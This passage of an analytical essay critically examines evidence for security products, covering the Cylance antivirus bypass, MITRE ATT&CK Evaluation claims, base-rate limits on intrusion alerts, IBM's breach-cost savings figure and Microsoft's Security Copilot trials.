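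The altered versions of all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 got through. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, said the method worked for about 85 per cent of files in a larger set. Cylance's own figure was 50 per cent. Even by that figure, half the altered files got through, whereas AV-TEST had found a detection rate of 97 per cent two years before. The results do not conflict, because AV-TEST measured performance against malware whose makers had mostly not studied Cylance's model. This closely fits Grigg's point that attackers move outside standard tests. Cylance had shown customers that slightly altering known malware would defeat signatures, and Skylight used a similar approach to get malware past Cylance's product.

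Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". In a response quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, it said it had removed the model features most open to tampering. It also said that machine learning remained the most effective tool against malware and that nearly all vendors had adopted it for that reason. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing on 18 July without telling Cylance first. CERT/CC lists the product as vulnerable until 21 July, so customers were exposed to a publicly described weakness for about three days. It is not known how long, if at all, attackers knew of it before it was published.

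## MITRE's attack simulations and the claim of 100 per cent detection

Besides antivirus programs, companies buy endpoint detection and response (EDR) products to catch intruders who log in with a stolen password and then use the computer's own tools. These products record activity on laptops and servers and raise an alert when a series of actions looks like an attack. The best-known public test of EDR products comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs cybersecurity programmes, some for the US government.

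In 2015 MITRE introduced ATT&CK, a catalogue of how real attackers behave. It lists their tactics, which are goals such as stealing passwords, and the techniques they use to reach each goal. MITRE began using the catalogue to test products in 2019. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that other testers each had their own process and scoring method, which made results inconsistent.

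### How an evaluation works

Each round of the ATT&CK Evaluations imitates one or more real groups of attackers. As Trifiletti describes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, analysts choose a group and work out its usual methods from threat reports and samples of its malware. Developers then build similar tools and a simulated company network, and write a scenario that runs from the break-in to the theft of data. Other engineers check what traces each step leaves, so that MITRE knows what a good product should detect.

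Vendors volunteer for the test and can tune their products for it. MITRE announces the attackers beforehand, so Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the test a kind of open-book exam. But Lex Crumpton, the technical lead, says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors receive a document setting out the scope without knowing which techniques MITRE will pick from it.

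Testing takes several days per vendor. In the 2024 round, according to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, the testers first ran the attacks to see what each product detected. Vendors then had a day to change their configuration, for example by adding detection rules or collecting more data, and try again. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* describes this as an optional fourth day on which vendors redo steps to try for a better result. In the protection tests, which came last, the product could block the attack, and MITRE recorded whether it did and how far the attacker had got.

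MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step but does not combine the results into a ranking. An older MITRE Engenuity page, *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, said that readers would find no "scores, rankings, or ratings" and that details of implementation and timing matter. The percentages in advertisements come from the vendors, who interpret the data in different ways. After the 2023 round, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100 per cent by counting steps that their products had logged without raising an alert.

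### The 2025 round and the vendors who stayed away

MITRE (2025) released the results of its seventh enterprise round of attack simulations on 10 December 2025. One scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving it access and gets around multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). The other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that uses custom malware and tries to stay hidden for long periods. For the first time, MITRE included attacks on cloud infrastructure, the computers and storage that companies rent from providers such as Amazon.

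The simulated network was also larger and more realistic than before, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. It included identity systems, which check who is logging in, and unmanaged devices, which do not run the vendor's software (a contractor's laptop, for example). Many of the products had a blind spot there.

Eleven vendors took part in 2025, down from 19 in 2024 and about 30 in both 2022 and 2023. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would stay out, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. All three said they wanted to put their resources into their products. Clancy accepted that the test takes a lot of staff time and that MITRE may have made it too hard that year. MITRE had also let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse.

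Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, gave a harsher explanation on LinkedIn, writing that the evaluations had become "vendor theater" and that companies were spending heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike had skipped the 2024 round but returned for 2025. Incentives probably matter too. Palo Alto Networks said it had already achieved 100 per cent detection in two rounds without configuration changes, so it had little to gain from a third perfect result and would have been embarrassed by anything less.

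Techzine argued that the test had become too easy to mean much. In 2022 and 2023 the average detection result was about 75 per cent, and in 2024 two-thirds of participants detected fewer than half of the steps. In 2025 the average was almost 100 per cent. This doesn't necessarily contradict Clancy, since everyone who spends months on expensive preparation could still score close to 100 per cent. But a buyer choosing between two products that both detected nearly everything learns very little from the detection results.

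### What CrowdStrike's 100 per cent covers

On the day the results came out, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its Falcon platform had achieved 100 per cent detection, 100 per cent protection and no false positives. It called the platform "AI-native" and said the results showed its real-world effectiveness. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) noted that several other vendors also advertised 100 per cent.

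According to CrowdStrike's *100% detection. 100% protection. Zero false positives*, all the detection results on the page come from the configuration change run, after CrowdStrike had watched the attack and had a chance to adjust Falcon. The first run is closer to what a customer faces, since a real intruder doesn't repeat the same attack after the defender has adjusted the product.

The protection figure rests on five attacks. MITRE planned seven protection tests but dropped the second, in which the attacker tampered with the trust between identity systems, because the testers found it difficult to distinguish the attack from legitimate administration. The sixth contained only harmless activity, to see whether products would block it.

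CrowdStrike says that Falcon stopped every malicious action, but its own description of the cloud test shows that the attacker completed three actions before Falcon intervened. The attacker logged in to an Amazon cloud account with stolen credentials, created a role with administrator's powers and launched a server with that role attached. Within seconds, Falcon recognised the sequence, cut off the stolen credentials and shut the server down, which is a good result for a defender.

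The same test can look excellent or dreadful depending on how the results are counted. In its press release *The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks*, VectorCertain counted the individual steps that rival products blocked, and reported that in the cloud test five of nine vendors blocked nothing and the other four blocked one step out of thirteen. VectorCertain was advertising its own product, which it said blocked 100 per cent. Its method also seems unfair, because a product that ends an attack at one step has no chance to block the later ones. MITRE's data also record how much the attacker had achieved before the product stepped in, which is a more useful measure for buyers.

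CrowdStrike's Falcon had no false positives in the only test of harmless activity, whereas Forrester reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something in that test. Cybereason nevertheless advertised "100% accuracy", and claimed 100 per cent detection without any configuration changes. Forrester also found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds, many of them of low or medium severity.

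The evaluations do not isolate AI's contribution. Vendors entered whole platforms that combined several modules, and nobody ran the same platform with the machine learning turned off. A perfect result could therefore come from excellent AI or from well-written conventional rules.

### Twenty attacks in a million events

Detecting every step is not always desirable. Forrester points out that some ATT&CK techniques are things ordinary staff do all day, such as opening a Unix shell, where programmers type commands. A product could detect that technique every time by raising an alert whenever anyone opened a shell. According to Techzine, some vendors in the 2024 round turned all kinds of background noise into alerts, which would overwhelm a real security team.

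Axelsson (2000) showed in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how useful a detection system can be. The base rate is how common a condition or event is, and the fallacy is to ignore it. Axelsson introduces the problem with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the test will probably flag the one who is ill, but also about 100 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having the disease.

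Attacks on a computer network are rarer still. Suppose that a network produces 1,000,000 events in a day, of which 20 are malicious, and that a product detects 99 per cent of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It raises 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 true alarms and 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

19.8 / (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 per cent. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent barely changes this, because it adds only a fifth of a true alarm. Lowering the false positive rate changes it a great deal:

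| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

An analyst who has found nothing in the last 49 alarms will probably not look hard at the fiftieth. For many security teams, a product that catches half of the malicious events but raises ten false alarms a day might be more useful than one that catches nearly all of them and raises a thousand.

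Real products group related events into a single case, so analysts have fewer items to open and the table overstates the workload for a product that groups well. The calculation still shows that a short noise test can establish little. Suppose a test contained 100 harmless actions and a product flagged none of them. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 harmless actions with no false alarms, and the example above suggests that even 0.1 per cent is far too high.

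### From the simulation to a working network

An ATT&CK Evaluation replays methods that analysts have already documented, so it can't measure how a product would handle an undocumented one. Even for known techniques, it tests only a few of the ways to carry them out. The security testing firm NetSPI calls the evaluations "a small-scale snapshot of what is possible".

The vendor's engineers also prepare the product, whereas most customers install it with something close to the default settings and have other work competing for their time. Picus Security, which sells software for simulating attacks, analysed more than 338 million simulations and reported in *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) that defences stopped just over a third of attackers' actions after a break-in. Picus profits when companies worry about weak defences, and its mix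 of attacks differs from MITRE's, so its figure does not refute any vendor's claim of 100 per cent detection. However, it suggests that few organisations get the results that vendors achieve in laboratory tests.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends red teams, groups of friendly hackers, to break into organisations that run essential services. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that they gained control of the whole network domain at both organisations, and that only one organisation's security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate a rate, but a red team in a live network tests the staff, the settings and the product together, whereas MITRE's enterprise round tests mainly the product.

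MITRE has partly answered the open-book objection with a separate evaluation of managed services, in which the vendor's own analysts watch the customer's systems. Vendors did not know the scenario in advance. According to an article in Pipeline, CrowdStrike's service reported 42 of the 43 techniques with its automatic blocking switched off. This result is better evidence of skill against an unannounced attack than the 2025 enterprise result. However, it applies to customers who pay for CrowdStrike's analysts, and is less informative about a hospital with two security staff of its own.

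The evaluations are easier to defend if one ignores the percentages. Trifiletti says that they show defenders which tools suit their environment and help vendors improve their products, and SentinelOne (2025) wrote, while withdrawing, that "nothing has come close" when they are done right. Forrester values them because security products are otherwise black boxes. The published data support this view, since they include things that no vendor would choose to advertise, such as blocked harmless activity, hundreds of alerts and the blind spot for unmanaged devices. Because vendors agree to take part, MITRE avoids the sort of lawsuit that NSS Labs faced over its tests, but vendors who expect to do badly can decline.

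### What changed in 2026

MITRE (2026) set up an advisory council in February to support the long-term future of ATT&CK. In March the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense advertised a new enterprise round in *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), with "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". The scoring framework is a notable shift for a programme that had always refused to give scores, and the promise of no vendor-controlled results seems to be a response to vendors' use of configuration changes. At least one vendor, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it would take part. No results appear to have come out by the start of December.

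Some of the largest vendors have joined a rival to MITRE's test. SE Labs, the British laboratory that had tested Cylance privately, launched a programme called PIVOT on 15 September, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. Its hackers carry out complete attacks in the style of known groups, and distinguish products that only notice an attack from those that interrupt it before serious harm. The participants include CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet, Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks, which had left MITRE's test a year earlier to concentrate its resources elsewhere. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts at Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence. This outside review would be an improvement, though PIVOT, like MITRE's test, uses known attackers and willing vendors.

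### A test that the winner distributes

Many tests that vendors advertise are less open than MITRE's. Check Point's *#1 AI-Powered Cyber Security Platform* (2025) promotes a Miercom assessment in which the company came first with 3.7 points out of 4. It calls Miercom a leading independent third-party tester and says that Check Point outperformed competitors by up to ten times on various measures.

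The cover of Miercom's *AI-Powered Cyber Security Platform Assessment* (2025) has the line "Licensed for Distribution by: Check Point". SC Media's *Benchmarking the Future of Cybersecurity*, a page offering the same report for download, lists Check Point as the sponsor. Check Point therefore had a commercial part in distributing the report, but this doesn't establish who paid for the testing or who chose its ten scenarios. A buyer should ask Miercom both questions before treating the result as independent. The choice of scenarios matters because the assessment centred on threat prevention, firewall architecture and AI-assisted management, which suit a firewall company better than one that specialises in detecting intruders on laptops.

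Selective publication is a further problem. Check Point (2026) reports that it came first in Miercom's 2026 benchmark for the fourth year running, with 99.8 per cent for overall security effectiveness. Suppose that five equally good vendors each commissioned a test built around their own strengths and publicised it only if they won. Buyers would see up to five honest reports with five different winners and never hear about the tests that vendors lost.

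Even respectable laboratories leave some of the products that fail out of their reports. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) names nine certified products out of "a large number" that took part, so a buyer cannot tell whether a missing product failed or never entered. MITRE publishes every participant's results, so Forrester could check Cybereason's claim of perfect accuracy against its results on harmless activity.

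## IBM's figure of $1.93 million saved per breach

Executives who approve security budgets usually want to know how much money a purchase will save, and a detection rate does not measure that. Every summer IBM, which sells security software and services, publishes a figure that seems to. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) lists "cost savings" of $1.93 million from extensive use of AI and automation in security, compared with using none.

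The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, conducts the study, and IBM sponsors it, analyses the data and publishes the results. For the 2026 edition, Ponemon studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). *Policy without control* (2026), a trade article by ComplexDiscovery, gives the averages behind the $1.93 million figure. Extensive users, 36 per cent of the sample, put the cost of their breach at $4.00 million, and non-users at $5.93 million. Extensive users took 215 days to find and contain the breach, 65 fewer than non-users.

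Earlier editions had similar gaps. The figures in the table come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2023*, SC Media for 2024, and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*.

| Edition | Cost gap between extensive users and non-users | Gap in days to find and contain a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.76 million | 108 |
| 2024 | $1.88 million | 98 |
| 2025 | $1.90 million | 80 |
| 2026 | $1.93 million | 65 |

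IBM attributed the savings to speed, writing in 2025 that quicker responses "directly equated to cost savings". But between 2023 and 2026, the gap between extensive users and non-users shrank by 40 per cent in days and grew by 10 per cent in dollars. If speed produced most of the savings, both should have shrunk, unless each day of delay had become far more expensive. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so small changes may mean nothing, but the pattern suggests that extensive users differ from non-users in ways that have little to do with speed.

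### How Ponemon arrives at a cost

Ponemon gets its cost figures from interviews, not accounting records. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) explains that, for each category of cost, interviewees mark a point on a line between a lower and an upper limit. They also give a separate estimate of indirect costs, such as the value of lost customers. Ponemon says this method protects confidentiality and persuades more organisations to take part. A post on Adam Shostack's blog, *Another critique of Ponemon's method for estimating 'cost of data breach'*, objected that firms could get decent estimates of several of these costs from their ledgers.

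For the 2025 edition Ponemon held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations, about six at each, with chief executives, finance heads, security staff and others who knew about the breach. The average cost of $4.44 million had four parts:

- $1.47 million for detecting and investigating the breach
- $0.39 million for notifying regulators and the people affected
- $1.20 million for the response afterwards, including legal fees and fines
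- $1.38 million for lost business

Lost business includes damage to reputation, so nearly a third of the total depends partly on guesses about what customers would otherwise have done. The study also leaves out very small and very large breaches. In 2026 the breaches studied ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

IBM introduced its current categories of AI use in 2023. It defined "extensive use" as integrating security AI and automation throughout operations with several different tool sets, "limited use" as applying them to one or two use cases, and "no use" as doing all the work manually. The 2025 edition keeps these labels in its chapter on security AI but does not define them there.

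These definitions combine AI with ordinary automation. A company that relies on simple scripts, such as a script that locks an account after ten failed logins, could count as an extensive user without any machine learning. An organisation that does all its security work by hand probably lacks a good deal besides AI. Respondents also classify themselves, and a security chief whose team handled a breach well may speak highly of its tools.

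IBM acknowledges in its limitations section that the sample is not scientific, so nobody can calculate margins of error from it, and that Ponemon did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. IBM believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. IBM also left organisational characteristics out of the analysis, and says the extent to which omitted variables explain the results "can't be determined".

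### From a correlation to a saving

Outside the limitations section, IBM writes as though AI caused the difference. In the 2025 edition, IBM wrote that AI and automation "continue to drive down breach costs", and in the next sentence called the finding a "correlation". In its press release that year, IBM (2025) said extensive users saved "an average $1.9 million". IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an article for executives, credits AI and automation with "delivering an average savings of USD 1.93 million per breach".

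In its 2026 press release, IBM broadened the claim by leaving out the word "extensively". It wrote that companies that reported using AI and automation had cut breach costs by almost $2 million. About a quarter of the sample used no AI or automation. Since the overall average was $4.99 million, the other three-quarters must have averaged about $4.7 million, which is about $1.25 million less than the non-users.

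Others repeat the causal claim. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that extensive users "reduced average breach costs by approximately $1.93 million". SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) told security leaders that the return-on-investment case for security AI was "now backed by a specific number". ComplexDiscovery, by contrast, called the figure a correlation and noted that the study does not control for the maturity of security programmes.

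IBM recommends using the figures to win budgets. The 2024 report gives a gap of $2.22 million for AI used in prevention and $1.88 million for AI use overall. IBM's *Cost of data breaches*, an article making the business case for security AI, uses the larger number and attributes it to the use of "modern technologies" in general.

In 2025 the average cost of a breach fell by $440,000, which IBM attributed to faster containment "driven by AI-powered defenses". Vishal Kamat, a vice-president at IBM, gave a similar explanation in Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025). However, AI use had barely changed. The share of extensive users rose from 31 to 32 per cent and that of limited users from 36 to 40 per cent, while non-users fell from 33 to 28 per cent. Even if AI caused the whole cost difference between these groups, the shift would have lowered the average by only about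 $66,000, or 15 per cent of the fall. Better tools might account for some of the rest, but IBM's report doesn't measure their quality.

In 2026 the share of extensive users rose again, to 36 per cent, but the average cost of a breach also rose, by 12 per cent to a record. This time IBM blamed attackers' use of AI. Both explanations may be partly right. But if defenders' AI gets the credit whenever costs fall and attackers' AI gets the blame whenever they rise, no year's results could count against the product, which is the problem Herley described.

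### What else the buyers of AI have

Organisations that can afford extensive AI may also have more staff, better backups and a rehearsed emergency plan. The 2025 edition contains some evidence of this. For each of 30 characteristics separately, IBM compared the cost of a breach at organisations that had it with the average cost. Breaches cost $223,503 less than average at organisations that used insights from AI and machine learning.

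Breaches also cost $196,951 less at organisations with "quantum security tools", which presumably protect data against future quantum computers. No quantum computer could break ordinary encryption during the period of the study, so the tools can hardly have made those breaches cheaper. More likely, organisations with the money and foresight to buy them also handle breaches well. Epidemiologists use this sort of comparison, called a negative control, to check whether a treatment appears to work on something it cannot affect. The apparent effect of AI insights is only about $27,000 larger than that of the quantum tools.

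Of the 30 characteristics, 21 were associated with lower costs. Their apparent savings add up to $3.77 million, or 85 per cent of the cost of an average breach. An organisation is very unlikely to be able to eliminate most of the cost of a breach by working through this list. More plausibly, the same well-run organisations have many of the characteristics, so the saving attributed to each one includes the effects of others.

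Staffing seems especially important. Organisations with a serious shortage of security skills had average breach costs of $5.22 million, against $3.65 million for those with little or no shortage. Extensive users of AI averaged $3.62 million that year, almost the same as the well-staffed organisations. Many organisations may belong to both groups, since it takes skilled people to run AI tools throughout a security operation.

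Location affects the cost of a breach even more than staffing does. The average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and $1.22 million in Brazil. IBM compares the raw averages of extensive AI users and non-users, so any difference in the two groups' mix of countries would affect the result. If the share of American organisations were ten percentage points higher among non-users than among extensive users, that alone would create a gap of about $650,000, a third of the $1.93 million.

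The comparison could also be biased against AI. In 2023 IBM found that breaches cost $3.31 million at organisations with fewer than 500 employees and $5.46 million at those with 10,001 to 25,000. If large or American organisations adopt AI more readily, the raw comparison makes AI look less useful than it is. IBM's published figures are not enough to determine which bias is stronger.

### Breaches that did not happen

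Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the study cannot show whether AI makes a breach less likely. IBM's figures give at best an estimate of *S* in Grigg's formula, the cut in cost (about 33 per cent in 2026), but no estimate of *s*, the cut in probability.

Suppose that AI really does save $1.93 million per breach, and that a firm has a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year. The expected saving is then

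0.02 × $1,930,000 = $38,600 a year

which is less than the salary of one security analyst in many countries. SecureWorld advised readers to set the saving of nearly $2 million against the cost of tools and staff. This comparison makes sense only for a firm that is certain to suffer a breach. A firm that spends $500,000 a year on AI for security would need a 26 per cent yearly chance of a breach to break even on the lower cost alone.

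Preventing breaches could be worth more. Non-users in the 2026 study averaged $5.93 million per breach, so with a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, their expected annual loss is $118,600. A product that halved the chance of a breach without reducing its cost would save $59,300 a year.

Studying only breached organisations can also make a good product look bad. Imagine 1,000 firms that together suffer 100 breaches a year, 80 costing $1 million each and 20 costing $10 million each. They then adopt a tool that stops 60 of the cheap breaches and none of the expensive ones.

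| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap breaches ($1 million each) | 80 | 20 |
| Expensive breaches ($10 million each) | 20 | 20 |
| Total cost | $280 million | $220 million |
| Average cost per breach | $2.8 million | $5.5 million |

The firms are $60 million better off, but the average cost of their breaches has almost doubled. A comparison like IBM's would suggest that the tool had added $2.7 million to each breach.

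A different tool could look good without preventing any losses. Suppose it only reveals 50 small breaches that the firms would otherwise have missed, each costing $1 million to deal with. The firms now have 150 breaches costing $330 million, and the average falls from $2.8 million to $2.2 million. In IBM's comparison, this would appear as a saving of $600,000 per breach. Detection tools are meant to find breaches that people would miss, so this effect could account for some of the gap IBM found. Finding a small breach may also stop it from growing into a large one, but the averages cannot separate that benefit from the effect of counting more small breaches.

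### The dispute over Ponemon's estimates

Critics were disputing Ponemon's numbers long before IBM linked them to AI. In 2015 Verizon, which publishes its own yearly report on breaches, estimated costs from 191 insurance claims and got very different results. The blog post *The hotly disputed black magic of data breach cost estimates* (Dissent, 2015) cites a *Fortune* article that put the cost of one stolen customer record between $0.58 and $201, the higher number being Ponemon's figure for the United States.

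Larry Ponemon, founder of the Ponemon Institute, replied (Ponemon Institute, 2015) that insurance claims cover only direct costs, that not all organisations have insurance, and that nobody had tested whether the claims were accurate. He added that the institute's average total cost fell within the range that Verizon's own model predicted for breaches of 10,000 to 100,000 records. Verizon's Jay Jacobs, interviewed in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How to Measure Data Breach Costs?*, said that Ponemon's cost per record does not work well for breaches of tens of millions of records. IBM and Ponemon also warn readers against using it that way.

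The cost per record predicted the cost of a breach poorly, even in Ponemon's own data. Data Driven Security's *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach* tested it on 115 American breaches whose costs Ponemon had published for 2013 and 2014. Multiplying the number of records by Ponemon's average explained 13 per cent of the variation in cost in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. By comparison, height explains about 25 per cent of the variation in people's weight. Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* applied the 2025 edition's cost per record to incidents from roughly the past 15 years and found a 74 per cent chance that the estimate would be wrong by 100 per cent or more, even for breaches of the size the figure is meant for.

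These criticisms only partly affect the $1.93 million figure, because IBM compares total costs to get it. Judging by the 2013 and 2014 data, the gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. The cost of individual breaches in those data had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of roughly $4 million. If the 2026 costs varied by a similar amount, a random sample of the same size would give a margin of error of about $0.8 million either way, well below $1.93 million. Bias is therefore a bigger worry than chance, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would not fix it.

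Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, analysed more than 12,000 security incidents from 2005 to 2015. Anderson's *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates* reports that Romanosky put the cost to the average firm at around $200,000, when Ponemon was reporting $4 million. A firm whose breach costs $200,000 cannot save $1.93 million on it. Both estimates may be reasonable for their own samples, since Ponemon excludes the smallest breaches and includes indirect costs. A small firm deciding what to spend on security should probably start from Romanosky's estimate.

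### Uses of the report

IBM's report is a reasonable source for what organisations believe a breach of a few thousand to about 115,000 records has cost them, and for how they divide that cost. In 2026, detection, investigation and lost business made up 63 per cent of the total. A firm planning its reserves or writing an emergency plan could use these estimates, preferably those for its own country. The gap in breach costs between users and non-users of AI is a good reason to test whether AI helps contain breaches, but not good evidence for a particular return on investment.

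The Ponemon Institute could make the comparison more informative without more interviews. In 2015 Larry Ponemon wrote that the institute's policy was to publish each participating company's cost with identifying details removed, which let Data Driven Security check the cost per record. The 2025 edition has no such list. If it included one, with each organisation's country, industry, size and level of AI use, outsiders could compare AI users and non-users of similar size in the same country and see how much of the $1.9 million gap remained.

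## Microsoft's trials of AI assistants for security analysts

In some studies of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff, Microsoft chose at random who got the tool, which avoided the confounding in IBM's comparison. These trials measure how quickly and accurately people do security tasks, which is still a proxy for security.

### What an analyst does with an alert

Analysts in a security operations centre spend much of their time on triage, deciding whether to close each alert or pass it to a more senior colleague. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe this work at a large university. An alert might appear because a campus computer has contacted a suspicious internet address. The analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the computer, finds out who owns it and writes a report. Each system has its own login and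 query format, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, and only a small fraction of it judging whether the attack is real.

Escalating an alert about harmless activity wastes colleagues' time. Closing an alert about a real attack is worse because, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, nobody may look at it again.

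An AI assistant such as Security Copilot uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise incidents, explain suspicious scripts, draft reports and suggest responses. A triage agent also looks up information about an alert and reaches a verdict. The analyst may then check the verdict, or the agent may close the alert by itself.

Vendors have sometimes advertised much more than their products could do. *Matching expectations and reality in AI systems* (2023), an evaluation from Ontario Tech University, tested a security product on live data and found that its "virtual security analyst" could do only three of a human analyst's eight tasks. It concluded that the marketing exaggerated. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the one at Banstola's university does most of the lookups for an alert. But a count of tasks doesn't measure how well the tool does them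 or how much it helps the person using it.

### The first randomised trials

Microsoft ran its first trials between October 2023 and January 2024, and Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) reported them in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*. One trial had 149 novices with basic IT skills. The other had 147 professionals who worked for Microsoft and other large companies through a staffing agency. A random half of each group got Copilot inside Microsoft Defender, the company's product for detecting and investigating attacks, and the rest got Defender alone. Everyone worked on two staged attacks, a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, and a fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attacks and wrote a summary.

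Professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions, 7 per cent higher than the 9.07 scored by those without it. The p-value was 0.04, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4 times in 100 if Copilot had no effect. The true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 14 per cent. Nearly all of the measured gain came from questions about the attackers' scripts.

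At equal accuracy, professionals with Copilot worked about 23 per cent faster overall. However, they took 26 per cent longer on the questions about how to respond to the attack, the part of the work closest to limiting harm. Edelman and colleagues suspect that loading time caused the delay, since Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and the response questions were by far the shortest task.

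Novices scored 35 per cent higher on accuracy with Copilot, a much larger gain than experienced analysts made, while the two groups' gains in speed were similar. Microsoft's 2025 customer e-book, *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, quotes the 35 per cent figure, but a buyer with an experienced team should expect a gain closer to 7 per cent.

The novices who used Copilot were poor judges of how much time it saved them. They estimated 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about 5 minutes longer. Part of the difference may be because some people without Copilot gave up and guessed. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any study that relies on users' own estimates.

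Professionals' written summaries also improved. Microsoft's experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many appeared in each summary. The average was 6.95 with Copilot and 4.67 without, a gain of 49 per cent. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and the grading instructions did not include a check for unsupported claims. A summary with seven true facts and three invented ones would get the same content score as one with only the seven. This is a serious gap because *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors.

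Microsoft designed the attacks, the questions and the working environment. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched Copilot's abilities and that the professionals had none of their usual tools. There was no queue of alerts and every participant knew that an attack had taken place, so the trials could not test whether Copilot helps people spot the rare real attack among harmless events. In *Selected Copilot Experiments*, his slides on Microsoft's wider research programme, Edelman (2024) calls field experiments the gold standard but lists privacy and the difficulty of measuring speed in everyday work as obstacles.

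### Thirty per cent faster in live operations

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) is a Microsoft study of customers' real incidents that did not assign the tool at random. It compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 matched organisations that had not, measuring mean time to resolution, the average time taken to close an incident. In the third month after adoption, Copilot users closed incidents 30 per cent faster. The p-value was 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the differences in the first two months were not statistically significant.

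If Copilot had no effect, there would be about a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one of three independent monthly comparisons would give a p-value below 0.05. The delay may still be real, because staff need time to learn a new tool.

Self-selection is probably a bigger problem. Matching can make the groups alike in characteristics that Microsoft can see in its data, but it cannot account for, for example, a new security chief who buys Copilot, hires three analysts and rewrites the procedures in the same quarter. Bono and colleagues say that such unobserved factors prevent a firm conclusion about cause, and they call the result an association.

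Closing incidents faster is also no improvement if analysts close real attacks by mistake. A follow-up by Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI in Live Operations*, therefore looked at how often organisations reopened incidents. According to Microsoft's e-book, the probability of reopening was 68 per cent lower with Copilot. This is only partly reassuring, because analysts reopen an incident when somebody notices a mistake. If nobody does, the incident stays closed and counts as a quick resolution. The follow-up also shares the earlier study's problem with unobserved differences between organisations.

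Microsoft's marketing claims more than its researchers did. The e-book *From Alert Fatigue to Proactive Defense* describes the 30 per cent reduction as "enabling faster threat containment". The other e-book claims an improvement that "minimizes adversary dwell time", the time an intruder spends inside a network before being removed. Neither study of live operations measured dwell time.

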